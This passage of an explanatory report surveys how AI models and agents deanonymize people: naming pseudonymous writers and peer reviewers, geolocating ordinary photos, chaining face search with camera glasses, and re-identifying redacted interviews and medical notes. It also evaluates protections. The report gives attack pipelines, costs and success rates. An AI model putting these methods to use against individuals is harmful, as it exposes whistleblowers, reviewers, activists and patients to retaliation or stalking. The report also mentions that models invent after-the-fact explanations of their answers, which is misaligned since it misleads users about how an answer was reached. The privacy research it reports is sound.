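| 10 | about 500 | 0.363 |

The scores for three and ten suspects aren't comparable with the 0.5 mark, because the agent also had to say which suspect it was. More samples helped up to about 300 articles. Without the measurements, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.681, even with 500 samples.

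When the agent had to find the author without being given a suspect, it almost always failed. It correctly identified no authors using web search, and 7.8% of them when the researchers gave it a prepared database of journalists and their articles. Older stylometry was similar, working well with few suspects and many samples. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a current model would probably do better, but given this result, simple measures of style are unlikely to explain what Fable 5.2 can do.

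The recent models probably combine the two kinds of evidence. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper on economic growth and happiness. It explained that the reviewer's position on a technical dispute narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and that British spelling with slightly foreign syntax ruled out most of them. This explanation is plausible, but it may not describe how the model reached the name. Piper found some of the reasons models gave for identifying her to be absurd, and she thinks models invent such reasons afterwards. Desai and colleagues had another model check factual claims in such explanations, and it found support for 96% of those it could assess. But a model can justify an answer with true facts that played no part in reaching it.

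### What happens to peer review

Double-blind review hides the identities of authors and reviewers from each other. Hiding the authors is meant to keep a famous name from influencing the verdict, and hiding the reviewers lets them criticise powerful colleagues without fear of retaliation.

Anonymous papers could often be traced to their authors long before language models. Desai and colleagues cite work from 2003 that identified authors 40% to 45% of the time from citations alone, and later studies that reached 73% using the text and references.

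Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, argue that removing citations and stylistic clues no longer helps hide who wrote a paper. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B only a paper's title and abstract, and asked it to pick the author from five researchers in the same field. It ranked the right one first 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. The paper reports a nearly fourfold advantage over twenty graduate researchers, who succeeded 11% of the time, but they are a poor baseline because they did worse than chance.

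Even that advantage depended on who the other four candidates were. When the researchers used a database that found closer rivals, the model narrowed the five candidates to an average of 2.78, and this shortlist included the true author 51% of the time. A random shortlist of that size would include the author about 56% of the time. The study shows that a model can use a paper's subject to rule out unlikely authors, but it's weak evidence that a model can use an abstract to tell close competitors apart.

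The loss of the reviewers' anonymity is newer and more serious. Somebody angry about a rejection can often narrow the search, because many conferences publish a list of their reviewers. Desai and colleagues repeated their test on 2,000 of the ICML reviews and gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the public list. Its success rate rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible success rate was 84%. The model identified about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on the list.

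Those reviewers wrote their reviews in 2020, when no tool could do this. They can't take them back, and deleting their other writing from the web would not remove it from models already trained on it. But an outsider would first need the text of a review. For most conferences, only the paper's authors and a few officials have it, though the authors are also the people most likely to hold a grudge.

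Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, doubts that universities will be content to rely on the restraint of curious authors. He also doubts that many more reviewers will sign their reviews, since signing is typically a privilege of senior people with secure jobs. A reader replied that philosophy already runs partly on an honour system. So many authors present drafts at conferences or post them online that reviewers could nearly always find out who wrote a paper, but many choose not to look. Such a system protects authors better than it protects reviewers, because a reviewer who looks up an author breaks a rule of a job they have agreed to do, while a rejected author has made no such commitment and has a stronger motive to look.

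Weinberg says AI may take over more of the reviewing. It already has to some extent, judging by the share of journal reviews that the detector flagged. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews are, for now, among the hardest to identify, which unfortunately gives people a reason to do it.

### Who loses most

People who write a lot in public have lost the most protection. The Reddit results show this clearly, because the researchers counted how often each user had posted in the same forum over a year.

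| Posts and comments in the forum over a year | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Fiction follows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 recognised every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but 4% of stories by authors without a profile there.

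This puts senior academics most at risk of being identified in peer review. Among the six researchers who shared their private reviews, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23% of theirs. Six people are too few to generalise from, but if the pattern holds, junior reviewers, who have the most to fear from retaliation, are still somewhat harder to name. A public list of reviewers may remove much of that advantage.

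A typical employee has published little, so a model will rarely name a whistleblower from memory. But the employer has a staff list and years of everyone's emails, which is the situation stylometry was designed for. Neither Zhang and Zhang nor Desai and colleagues tested a leaked memo against a company's email archive. The ICML experiment suggests that a list of names helps a great deal when the model already has information about the people on it, and the news experiment suggests that many samples help when it doesn't. An employee who writes anonymously about a small team should expect little protection from having no public profile.

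Dissidents vary more in how easy they are to identify. An exiled journalist who signs some articles and publishes others anonymously is, like Piper, probably easy to recognise. A student who has never published anything is much harder to name, but a model may name one of the student's friends instead, as Claude did in Piper's test. A secret police force might act on that guess. Much of the evidence so far comes from writing in English, so the risk in other languages is less certain.

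Even people who are hard to identify today have less protection than they did a few months ago. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, identified 31%. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting, but raising Opus 5.5 to the same setting barely helped in a smaller test. Giving Fable 5.2 the most time to reason raised its success rate from 8% to 44% for users it rated as slightly familiar, although there were only 19 such accounts. For users it rated as unfamiliar, the rate rose from zero to 8%.

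A model that recognises a writer can sometimes also imitate them. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. The model had rated 166 of the users as familiar and recognised them from real comments. For 74 of these 166 (45%), it attributed at least one of the fakes to the user being imitated. An employer who relies on a model to identify the author of a leak could therefore accuse someone whose style the leaker had imitated.

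## Photographs that do not say where or who

A phone usually stores the date and its GPS coordinates in each photograph's file, in a hidden record called EXIF metadata. In December 2012, the magazine Vice published a picture of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was hiding from the Belizean police, and forgot to delete the metadata. Readers found coordinates that placed him in Guatemala.

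*GeoCloak* (2026) notes that major platforms and operating systems have begun to remove coordinates from photographs by default. This protects people from other users more than from the platforms. Liu, Deng and colleagues write in *Mission*, a 2025 study of AI geolocation, that Facebook and Instagram strip the metadata from uploaded pictures but keep it in separate databases.

Removing the coordinates seemed enough because few people could do geolocation, which here means working out where someone took a photograph from what it shows. Most viewers could recognise a famous building, but they could place an ordinary street only if they already knew it or had hours to search. Some people did search that hard. In a Japanese case from 2019, a man enlarged a young singer's selfie, used Google Street View to identify the railway station reflected in her eyes, waited for her there and attacked her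 near her home. The woman with the uncaptioned holiday photographs had no protection against someone like him, but she was safe from anyone less obsessed.

### Reading a roadside

The best human geolocators play GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a random Street View scene and guess where it is. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, located one road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia. He starts with roads and electricity poles because they often look the same throughout a country, then looks at plants and architecture.

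*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collects 800 such explanations from Casapu and two other top players. The players mentioned infrastructure most often, then vegetation and architecture. For instance, a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap points to Austria or the former Yugoslavia. Some of their clues exist only in the game, such as the quality of the Street View camera, so a champion's score may overstate how well he could locate a stranger's holiday photo.

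Language models that accept images use similar evidence. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Where You Think* that models use broad features, such as climate and terrain, mostly to find the region, and small, distinctive local details to find the exact spot. Someone who checks a photo only for landmarks before posting it may therefore miss the details that best reveal where it was taken.

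A model's account of its own reasoning is less trustworthy than Casapu's. Talreja and colleagues compared models' explanations with the experts'. Those from small open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored only slightly better than those from a model that had been given the answer but not the picture. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that models recognise a country first and look for supporting evidence afterwards. Piper suspected that models had likewise recognised her prose first and found their reasons afterwards.

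### Cells, stored pictures and words

Researchers have been automating photo geolocation since 2008, at first with systems built only for that task. One approach divides the map into cells and trains a neural network on photographs with known coordinates to choose the right cell. Cell size limits its accuracy. If 10,000 equal cells covered all the world's land, each would be about 15,000 square kilometres, so even a correct answer would only narrow the location to an area half the size of Belgium. Smaller cells are more precise, but many would contain too few photographs to train the network on.

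Another approach compares the new picture with a large collection of stored ones and returns the location of the closest match. It can be very precise where the collection is dense, but does badly where there are few pictures or the street has changed. Hybrid systems choose a cell first and then refine the location. All of these methods required someone to assemble the photographs and build the software, so geolocation remained specialist work.

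To use a general-purpose language model, a person only has to upload a photograph and ask a question. The model can describe the clues, suggest a few places and search the web for the name on a shopfront. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its strategy based on how difficult the picture is and can run a reverse image search for similar pictures online.

Searching helps only if the picture contains something worth searching for. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the mean error of the model GPT-4o rose from 793 to 1,470 kilometres when it was given reverse image search results, probably because most of them were irrelevant. Letting a model turn the camera was more useful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its mean error by 30.6% after five guesses, each with a new view from the same spot.

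False coordinates may not mislead a model either. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a test in which a GeoGuessr player gave OpenAI's o3 pictures with invented GPS data. In one case the model flagged that the coordinates were in suburban Bangkok, while the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes.

### From 6% to 66% within a kilometre

Published success rates vary widely, mainly because researchers test different kinds of pictures. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models, covering 25 of them on four collections of images. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models on a benchmark called EarthWhere, whose hardest pictures come from online videos in which somebody works out a location step by step. Shi and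 colleagues assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything else that directly gave the location away.

| Test | Images | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Jay and colleagues, February 2025 | 1,602 Street View images, mostly urban | Median error of 183 km |
| Grainge and colleagues, August 2025 | Photos like those on social media | 61% within 1 km |
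| Grainge and colleagues, August 2025 | 3,000 varied photos from the website Flickr | 19% within 1 km |
| Grainge and colleagues, August 2025 | 500 street views from around the world | 12% within 100 km |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 20,000 images from a mixed collection | 29% within 1 km |
| Qian and colleagues, October 2025 | Scenes from YouTube, mostly European and American | 66% within 1 km |
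| Qian and colleagues, October 2025 | Scenes from the video site Bilibili, mostly Chinese | 6% within 1 km |
| Shi and colleagues, October 2026 | 525 ordinary outdoor photos without landmarks | 26% within 1 km |

GPT-4.1 produced all three of Grainge and colleagues' results. It placed 61% of the social-media-like photos within one kilometre, but only 12% of the street views within 100 kilometres, a radius that covers 10,000 times the area. About 85% of the social-media-like photos contained text, such as a sign. People also photograph what makes a place distinctive, whereas a mapping car records whatever it passes, often an empty road.

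Region also matters, and the gap between YouTube and Bilibili probably reflects how much the models have learned about each part of the world, as Qian and colleagues suggest. The 6% is rough because it appears to represent three pictures out of 47. The YouTube result may be too high, because a person had already shown those scenes could be solved.

The figures from Liu and colleagues deserve some caution. They also report that their system placed 91.4% of images within 200 kilometres and 99.3% within 2,500, with an average error of 499 kilometres. These numbers can't all describe the same images, because the average would be about 336 kilometres even if every guess were as far off as its distance band allows.

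Light Stalking's *Removing Exif Data Is No Longer Enough* reports a higher figure from the security company McAfee, which tested two open-weight models on 21,236 travel photographs. The models named the right city and country for 91% and 87% of them. McAfee sells privacy products, and travel photographs tend to show a city's famous sights. But both models can run on a private computer, where no AI company can block the request.

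The result from Shi and colleagues is the best guide for someone who posts ordinary pictures of her surroundings. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model, so a stronger one would probably do better. But most of the 525 photographs came from existing public collections, which the model may have seen in training, and none were taken indoors.

### As good as a champion?

The 2025 results are already out of date, and the comparison with people has changed too. In the test by Jay and colleagues, eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience had a median error of 3,737 kilometres, about 20 times that of the best model. *GeoAgent* (2026) recruited six beginners and intermediate players, whose average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 kilometres, and concluded that leading models outperform non-experts.

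The best models perform close to expert level. In GeoRC, the three champions named the right country for 90% to 97% of scenes, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so for 91%. Casapu said in July 2026 that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat the top models.

In November, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, published a harder test of 23 models, using 42 rounds from the finals of the game's world championship. GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points per round, and researchers approximate its scoring as

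score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492)

where d is the error in kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 kilometres. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352, equivalent to 207 kilometres. When the researchers stopped it from moving along the street, it scored 4,646. Many models scored badly because they explored until they ran out of steps and never gave an answer.

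The players had an interactive map but only one minute, while the models had up to 40 steps but no map. Taking the better of two players also favors the humans. The test leaves out the newest models, such as Gemini 4. In September 2026, Anthropic said its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Its chart, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, shows the models' errors on 6,000 photographs beside those of GeoGuessr players in a 2024 study. The tasks differed, because those players saw full Street View panoramas rather than single photographs. The investigative group Bellingcat tested the claim. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, reported big improvements but concluded that humans remain key.

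GeoGuessr scores are also a poor measure of the danger to privacy, because they hardly differ between the right neighbourhood and the wrong side of the city, a difference that would matter to a stalker. Under the formula, a guess one kilometre off earns 4,997 points and a guess ten kilometres off earns 4,967. In another part of the same benchmark, the five best models named the right country in more than 80% of cases but the right street in only 27% to 45%, though just 11 questions asked for a street.

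Whether a model beats Casapu matters little to the woman with the holiday photographs. He was never likely to look at them, but her acquaintances were, and models now give them a skill that few people had.

### What a location is worth to a stranger

Shi and colleagues paid about 17 cents per picture and located 26% of the pictures to within a kilometre. The search therefore breaks even when a location that precise is worth 67 cents. At these rates, ten thousand photographs would cost about $1,730 and yield some 2,570 such locations.

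Locating a photograph to within a kilometre narrows the search to about three square kilometres, which would hold almost 16,000 people at 5,000 residents per square kilometre. But most people post more than one picture. If each photograph of someone's neighbourhood had an independent 26% chance of revealing it, at least one of ten would do so about 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since a street that is hard to place in one photograph is probably hard to place in the next. The searcher also has to know which guess is right, but this is easier than checking a name because anyone can compare the picture with Street View, and several guesses in the same district support one another.

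The harm this has done so far is harder to establish than the capability. Shi and colleagues cite a US Justice Department estimate that 2.7 million Americans aged 16 or over were victims of stalking with technology in 2019, but that estimate covers every kind of technology and predates these models. The Japanese attacker worked by hand. The clearest evidence that people want to misuse AI for this comes from GeoSpy, a commercial geolocation tool. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2025 that some people had tried to use it to find particular women, and that the company then closed it to the public.

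Privacy International's February 2026 report, *Nowhere to Hide?*, mostly considers possible harms, including covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, and platforms making money from locations their users never chose to share. It warns that people may stop attending protests or speaking freely if any picture can reveal their location. Privacy International worked with researchers from three of the four universities behind Grainge and colleagues' study, so its warning isn't independent confirmation of the study's results.

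Privacy International pays particular attention to gendered threats and authoritarian governments, and says most people don't know that widely available tools can work out where a photograph was taken. Liu and colleagues imagine an activist at a confidential meeting in a remote area. Someone else posts a photograph, and an adversary uses it to work out the activist's location. Their study includes no such case, but the example shows why the activist's own caution may not be enough. Unlike phone location records, a photograph can reveal where someone was without any company's cooperation.

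### The same skill in an investigator's hands

Long before computers could work out where a photograph was taken, people did so to expose false claims. Frederick Cook said he had reached the summit of Denali, North America's highest mountain, in 1906, and offered a photograph as proof. Others later traced the picture to a different mountain.

Human rights investigators use the same method on videos of killings. In 2018 BBC Africa Eye examined footage of soldiers shooting two women and two small children, which Cameroon's government had dismissed as fake. The reporters matched a ridge in the background to a place in the far north of the country. A Cameroonian military court later convicted several soldiers. Such work can take many people weeks, so most footage is never examined this way. A small newsroom may therefore gain more from a cheap model that can do the work than a government with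 its own analysts would.

Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one (quoted in Willison 2025). The job gets done sooner, but someone still has to check the result, as Bellingcat's own tests show. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a republished Bellingcat article from August 2025, describes a test photograph of a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models identified the country but not the town, and many of them named Scheveningen, a resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Two versions of GPT-5 placed the beach in France. Only Google's AI Mode named the right town, Noordwijk.

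Columbia Journalism Review found in 2025 that models identified a photograph's location more often than its date, and its date more often than its photographer, and that a mistake about the location often led to mistakes about the rest. The chatbot Grok, for example, mistook a flood in Spain for one in Venice. Such mistakes matter more to investigators than to stalkers, who lose only some time, because placing a massacre in the wrong village may discredit true evidence. Investigators therefore need explanations they can check against the picture, but Talreja and colleagues found that models are still worse than experts at producing them.

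### Searching for a face

A photograph of a stranger used to be almost useless for identifying them unless the viewer could show it to someone who knew them. Face search changed this before language models could read images.

Face search works much like the search stage that matched pseudonymous accounts. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the service returns the pictures in its database whose vectors are closest to that of the face being searched. It can find only people whose pictures are in the database. Police forces had long searched their own mugshots, which limited them to people already on file.

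Clearview AI, an American company, removed that limit by copying pictures from Facebook, YouTube and many other websites. Kashmir Hill revealed in the New York Times in January 2020 that Clearview had collected more than three billion pictures and was selling searches to the police. The company has since claimed to have more than 50 billion. PimEyes offers a similar service to anyone who pays a monthly fee. It searches pictures on the open web and tells customers to look only for themselves, but they can upload someone else's face. No detective could have compared a stranger's face with billions of others, so these services do more than make old detective work easier.

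Very large databases also contain many lookalikes. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of a billion different people's faces would return about 1,000 wrong matches. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after Louisiana investigators relied on a Clearview match. He spent almost a week in jail.

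### Glasses that find a name

A face search on PimEyes returns pictures and links, and somebody has to read the linked pages to find a name. In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that a language model could do that reading. They wore Meta's camera glasses, which look much like ordinary Ray-Bans, and sent the video to a computer that ran a face search on the people in view. A language model worked out a likely name from the results, and a people-search website that uses data brokers' records supplied details such as a home address. The students' phones displayed the name and details. In their video they greet strangers on public transport as if they had met before.

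All the components were already on sale, and the students connected them so that nobody had to do the work in between. They said they wanted to raise awareness, and they didn't release their software. Their video shows that the method can work, but not how often it names the right person.

Governments and companies have since pursued similar tools. In June 2025, 404 Media reported that US immigration officers had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares the face of a person in front of them with government photographs. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to let its glasses identify people.

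### A name and a neighbourhood

Place and face together reveal more than either does alone, because each narrows the candidates that the other leaves. If the photograph comes from a city whose residents make up 0.2% of the faces in the database, knowing the city cuts the 1,000 lookalikes in the earlier example to about two. Similarly, if a face search produces a name that 40 people share, a photograph taken outside the subject's home may show which of the 40 entries in a property register is hers.

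This also makes partial precautions weaker than they look. If someone blurs her face in some pictures and crops out the street in others, a searcher who knows that they come from the same account can learn where she was from the first set and who she is from the second. The geolocation tests above gave models single scenes without a name or a posting history, so they don't measure how much a whole account would reveal.

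## Datasets released without names

Hospitals, companies and researchers usually delete the names from records about people before releasing the records for others to study. The remaining details often match only one person, but someone must compare them with a second source to learn who that person is.

### Joining two tables

A linkage attack re-identifies records by matching them to a list that includes names. Suppose a hospital publishes the first three columns of this invented table, and someone then buys the local voter list and looks for people with the same details.

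| Hospital record | Postcode, birth date and sex | Diagnosis | Voters with the same details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20417, 3 May 1961, female | Breast cancer | Ruth Adler |
| B | 20417, 19 November 1984, male | Depression | Paul Brandt, Tom Reyes |
| C | 20431, 8 February 1990, female | Asthma | None |

The searcher has probably learned Ruth Adler's diagnosis, though the record could belong to another woman with the same details who never registered to vote. Record B fits two men on the voter list, and the woman in record C isn't on it.

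These three facts identify people well because they have so many combinations. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 58,400. If a postcode has 10,000 residents spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is e^(−10,000/58,400), or about 84%. The best-known estimate is in Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), which used summary data from the 1990 US census and found that 87% of Americans were probably unique by five-digit ZIP code, birth date and sex. The *Identifiability Project* page of her research group, the Data Privacy Lab, gives 53% with town in place of ZIP code and 18% with county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the calculation with the 2000 census and got 63% instead of 87%.

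Sweeney also showed that the method works on real people. In the 1990s she used a $20 voter list to find the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset covering 135,000 patients. Later her team tried it on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had published their DNA and health data. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct.

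Film ratings and location records can also single people out. In the 2008 Netflix attack, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few film ratings could link one of about half a million subscribers to a public IMDb profile. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. To name one of them, though, a searcher still has to know four places where that person was, and when.

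### Why so few people tried it

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found only 14 published attacks, on any kind of data, that had re-identified someone. Researchers carried out 11 of them to demonstrate or measure the risk. The attacks re-identified 26% of records on average, but only two of them used data that had been de-identified to a recognised standard.

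Only one attack was on health data that met such a standard, the American Safe Harbor rule. It correctly re-identified 2 of 15,000 records, or 0.013%. Safe Harbor requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier. It allows the year of birth but not the full date, and only the first three digits of the ZIP code, if more than 20,000 people live in that area. Eighty birth years and two sexes make 160 combinations, so on average at least 125 people in the area share each one.

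News reports suggest that re-identification attacks remained rare. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, searched five years of coverage, up to September 2021, in more than 10,000 American publications. They found 186 stories about re-identification, of which 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data. They suggest that hacking hospitals was a better option for criminals, because stolen records come with names and social security numbers.

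Lermen and colleagues attributed the rarity to effort, since unstructured data needed a skilled investigator. Some specialists built this reasoning into their advice on releasing data. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk* (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2015) uses the same condition as Herley, that an attempt must pay for itself. It sets the cost at $4 per record, roughly what an online data broker charged.

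Somebody with a strong reason could always re-identify people by hand. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of drug reactions, matched one record to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman, contacted her family and made a programme about the drug. El Emam and colleagues also mention a story about a banker who used loan applications to find his customers in a cancer registry. Someone like that has no reason to publish his results, so there have probably been more attacks than are known.

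### Scientists who talked about their work

Classic linkage attacks needed the same kind of information in both sources, such as a column of birth dates. An interview has no such columns, and a scientist may describe a project over several pages without using any phrase from its title. Somebody has to understand the description and then find the publication.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had removed names and some other details. The interviewer had asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent project from first idea to final output.

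Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work, from a collection of interviews with 125 scientists. An agent with web search then looked for the publications, and Li accepted its answer for six of the 24. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Finding a paper only narrows the search to its authors, but some of the six interviews were about dissertations, which have a single author. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 scientists from the same collection and accepted nine matches. The two sets of matches cover about 5% and 7% of the 125 scientists, respectively.

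Nobody has confirmed the matches. Li read each interview against the publication and accepted a match only if fine details agreed, such as the methods, timeline and team make-up. The agent reported high confidence in a seventh match, but Li rejected it because the project was probably still under review. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of the 11 names their agent proposed because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. They say the exact accuracy of both studies "cannot be fully verified". The accepted matches are probably mostly right, because two projects rarely agree in so many details, but a careful reader can still mistake one member of a research team for another.

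Ko and colleagues also matched six of the scientists, though they can't tell whether these are the same six as Li's. They could confirm one match in a different collection, the ChatGPT conversations of at most 12 people they knew. They masked the names and gave an agent 30 of the conversations, and it correctly named one of the people.

Li warned Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people said would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of the scientists criticised their collaborators or admitted doubts about their own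 technical skills. People who agree to publish such remarks without their names may not realise that a stranger can identify them for 50 cents.

### Invented interviews with known answers

To measure re-identification properly, researchers need interviews whose subjects' identities they already know. For this purpose, Wen and Li invented the 822 AgentDoxx interviews described in the first section. Language models collected facts from web pages the subjects had linked to, then wrote conversations about AI at work that hinted at those facts. When 30 people judged whether interviews were real or invented, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

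The best five of the 15 model configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of these five used open-weight models. In 506 of the 822 interviews (62%), at least one of the 15 configurations named the right person.

These rates are somewhat generous, because a model succeeded if any of the names it proposed was right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash proposed about two and a half names per interview. A searcher would still have to choose among the names, but those that the strongest configurations propose with high confidence are usually right, as the first section described.

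The hard part was finding a page about the right person. When the subject's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the configuration that searched best found the name in only 53% of interviews. Even with search turned off, some models could still name subjects from memory.

Professors were the easiest to identify. On average, the configurations confidently and correctly named 51% of them, but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are listed online and together rarely match anyone else, while an actor shares a film credit with the rest of the cast.

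### Why 48% became 3.4%

In Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, by contrast, the same researchers found only the 43 matches, or 3.4%, mentioned earlier.

Much of the gap probably comes from who the subjects were. Everyone in AgentDoxx had a public web page, and the interviews drew on facts from it, so the clues usually matched something online. In the real collection, 1,000 of the 1,250 people came from the general workforce, and an office manager's account of her week may match nothing online. Confirmed matches were more common among the scientists than in the general workforce.

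The two tests also counted success differently. For the real interviews, Wen and Li ran the search up to four times and kept a match only if at least three runs named the same person, two of them with high confidence. That rule removes many false matches, but also some true ones that the agent found only once. Wen and Li used GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model that they didn't test on the invented interviews, so the comparison doesn't show how many matches a stronger model would have found.

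The 48% figure is therefore a fair guide for people who already have a public profile and talk about the work they are known for. For a mixed group of professionals, 3.4% is a better guide, but a better model would probably identify more of them, and some of the 43 matches may be wrong. Even at 3.4%, a company that published a million such interviews would expose about 34,000 people.

### Masks, false details and instructions

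Wen and Li also tested ways of protecting the interviews. They chose 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved and tried 12 configurations on each, so the success rate without protection is higher than in the main test.

| Protection | Average share of people named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then rewording | 45.9% |
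| Removing the passages most likely to help a searcher | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Leaving the text alone and telling the model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking names is standard practice for large collections of text, but it gave the least protection. It changed only 0.42% of the characters, and the model Kimi K3 still named 85.3% of the people. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases that contain little for the software to mask, such as a job described together with a project and the years it took.

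Inserting false details worked better, but several models detected that these contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. At least one model named the right person in 99 of the 143 interviews. False details also make the data less useful, since a researcher studying how nurses use AI can't work with interviews in which some nurses are described as dentists.

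Removing selected phrases did about as well without adding anything false. Wen and Li trained a small model on the records of earlier searches to mark the phrases that had helped the agents find people, then deleted those phrases, about 2.6% of the text. They haven't tested whether this works on other groups of people, or whether the edited interviews are still useful for research.

The instruction to protect privacy had the lowest average, but its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than before. When a model named nobody, the right name had still appeared in its search results 37% of the time, and 58% of the time the model still described the person, sometimes closely enough for a reader to search for them. An instruction like this may stop a model from naming people by accident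 during other work, but it doesn't stop someone who runs an open-weight model without it.

### Medical notes

Doctors' notes have some of the same weaknesses as interviews, because they mention jobs, families and hobbies as well as illnesses. Hospitals rely on software to remove identifiers, but it does not always work on notes from elsewhere. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another collection, while older tools that look words up in a dictionary found 97%.

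Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested what can be learned about patients from notes redacted by such software. They used 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital system. From the redacted notes, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict each patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether their area was richer or poorer than the median, as well as the year and month of the note. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, on a scale where random guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100, it scored 78 with the redacted notes and 83 with the originals. Even the diagnosis alone gave a score of 59, because some illnesses are more common in some neighbourhoods than in others.

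The researchers then calculated how often someone would pick the right patient by matching these guesses to a full list of patients and choosing at random among those who fit. The highest rate was 0.34%, or about one patient in 300, which was 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common answer.

That result doesn't measure what a current agent could do, and it may be too high for some searchers and too low for others. It may be too high because it assumes the searcher has a full list of patients. To use all six facts, the searcher would also need the list to show each person's insurance and when they were treated, which a voter list doesn't. It may be too low because the method uses only those six facts from the note. They have 5,760 possible combinations, so even perfect guesses could pick out at most about 3.4% of 170,283 patients. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a pregnant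 patient who loves dressage. Their method could use that hobby only as a hint about her neighbourhood, whereas an agent could look for her in riding competition results. They expect an agent with web search to do better than their model, but did not test one.

An agent could also repeat the Canadian broadcaster's search of the obituaries for many patients at once. But many patients are probably harder to name than the scientists were, because most hospital visits leave no public trace, while scientists publish their projects so that others will find them. The most likely exceptions are patients with a rare illness or an accident that made the news. Outsiders also can't download most hospital notes as they could Anthropic's interviews, and researchers have to sign an agreement before they can use MIMIC, a widely used intensive-care database.

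### Ratings, search logs and tables

AI has made less difference for data already in neat columns, because ordinary software could always match it. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 subscribers. They gave agents a few of one subscriber's ratings, with some stars and dates slightly wrong, and asked which of the 1,000 records the ratings came from. They compared the agents with the 2008 method, whose better results appear here.

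| Ratings known | 2008 method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
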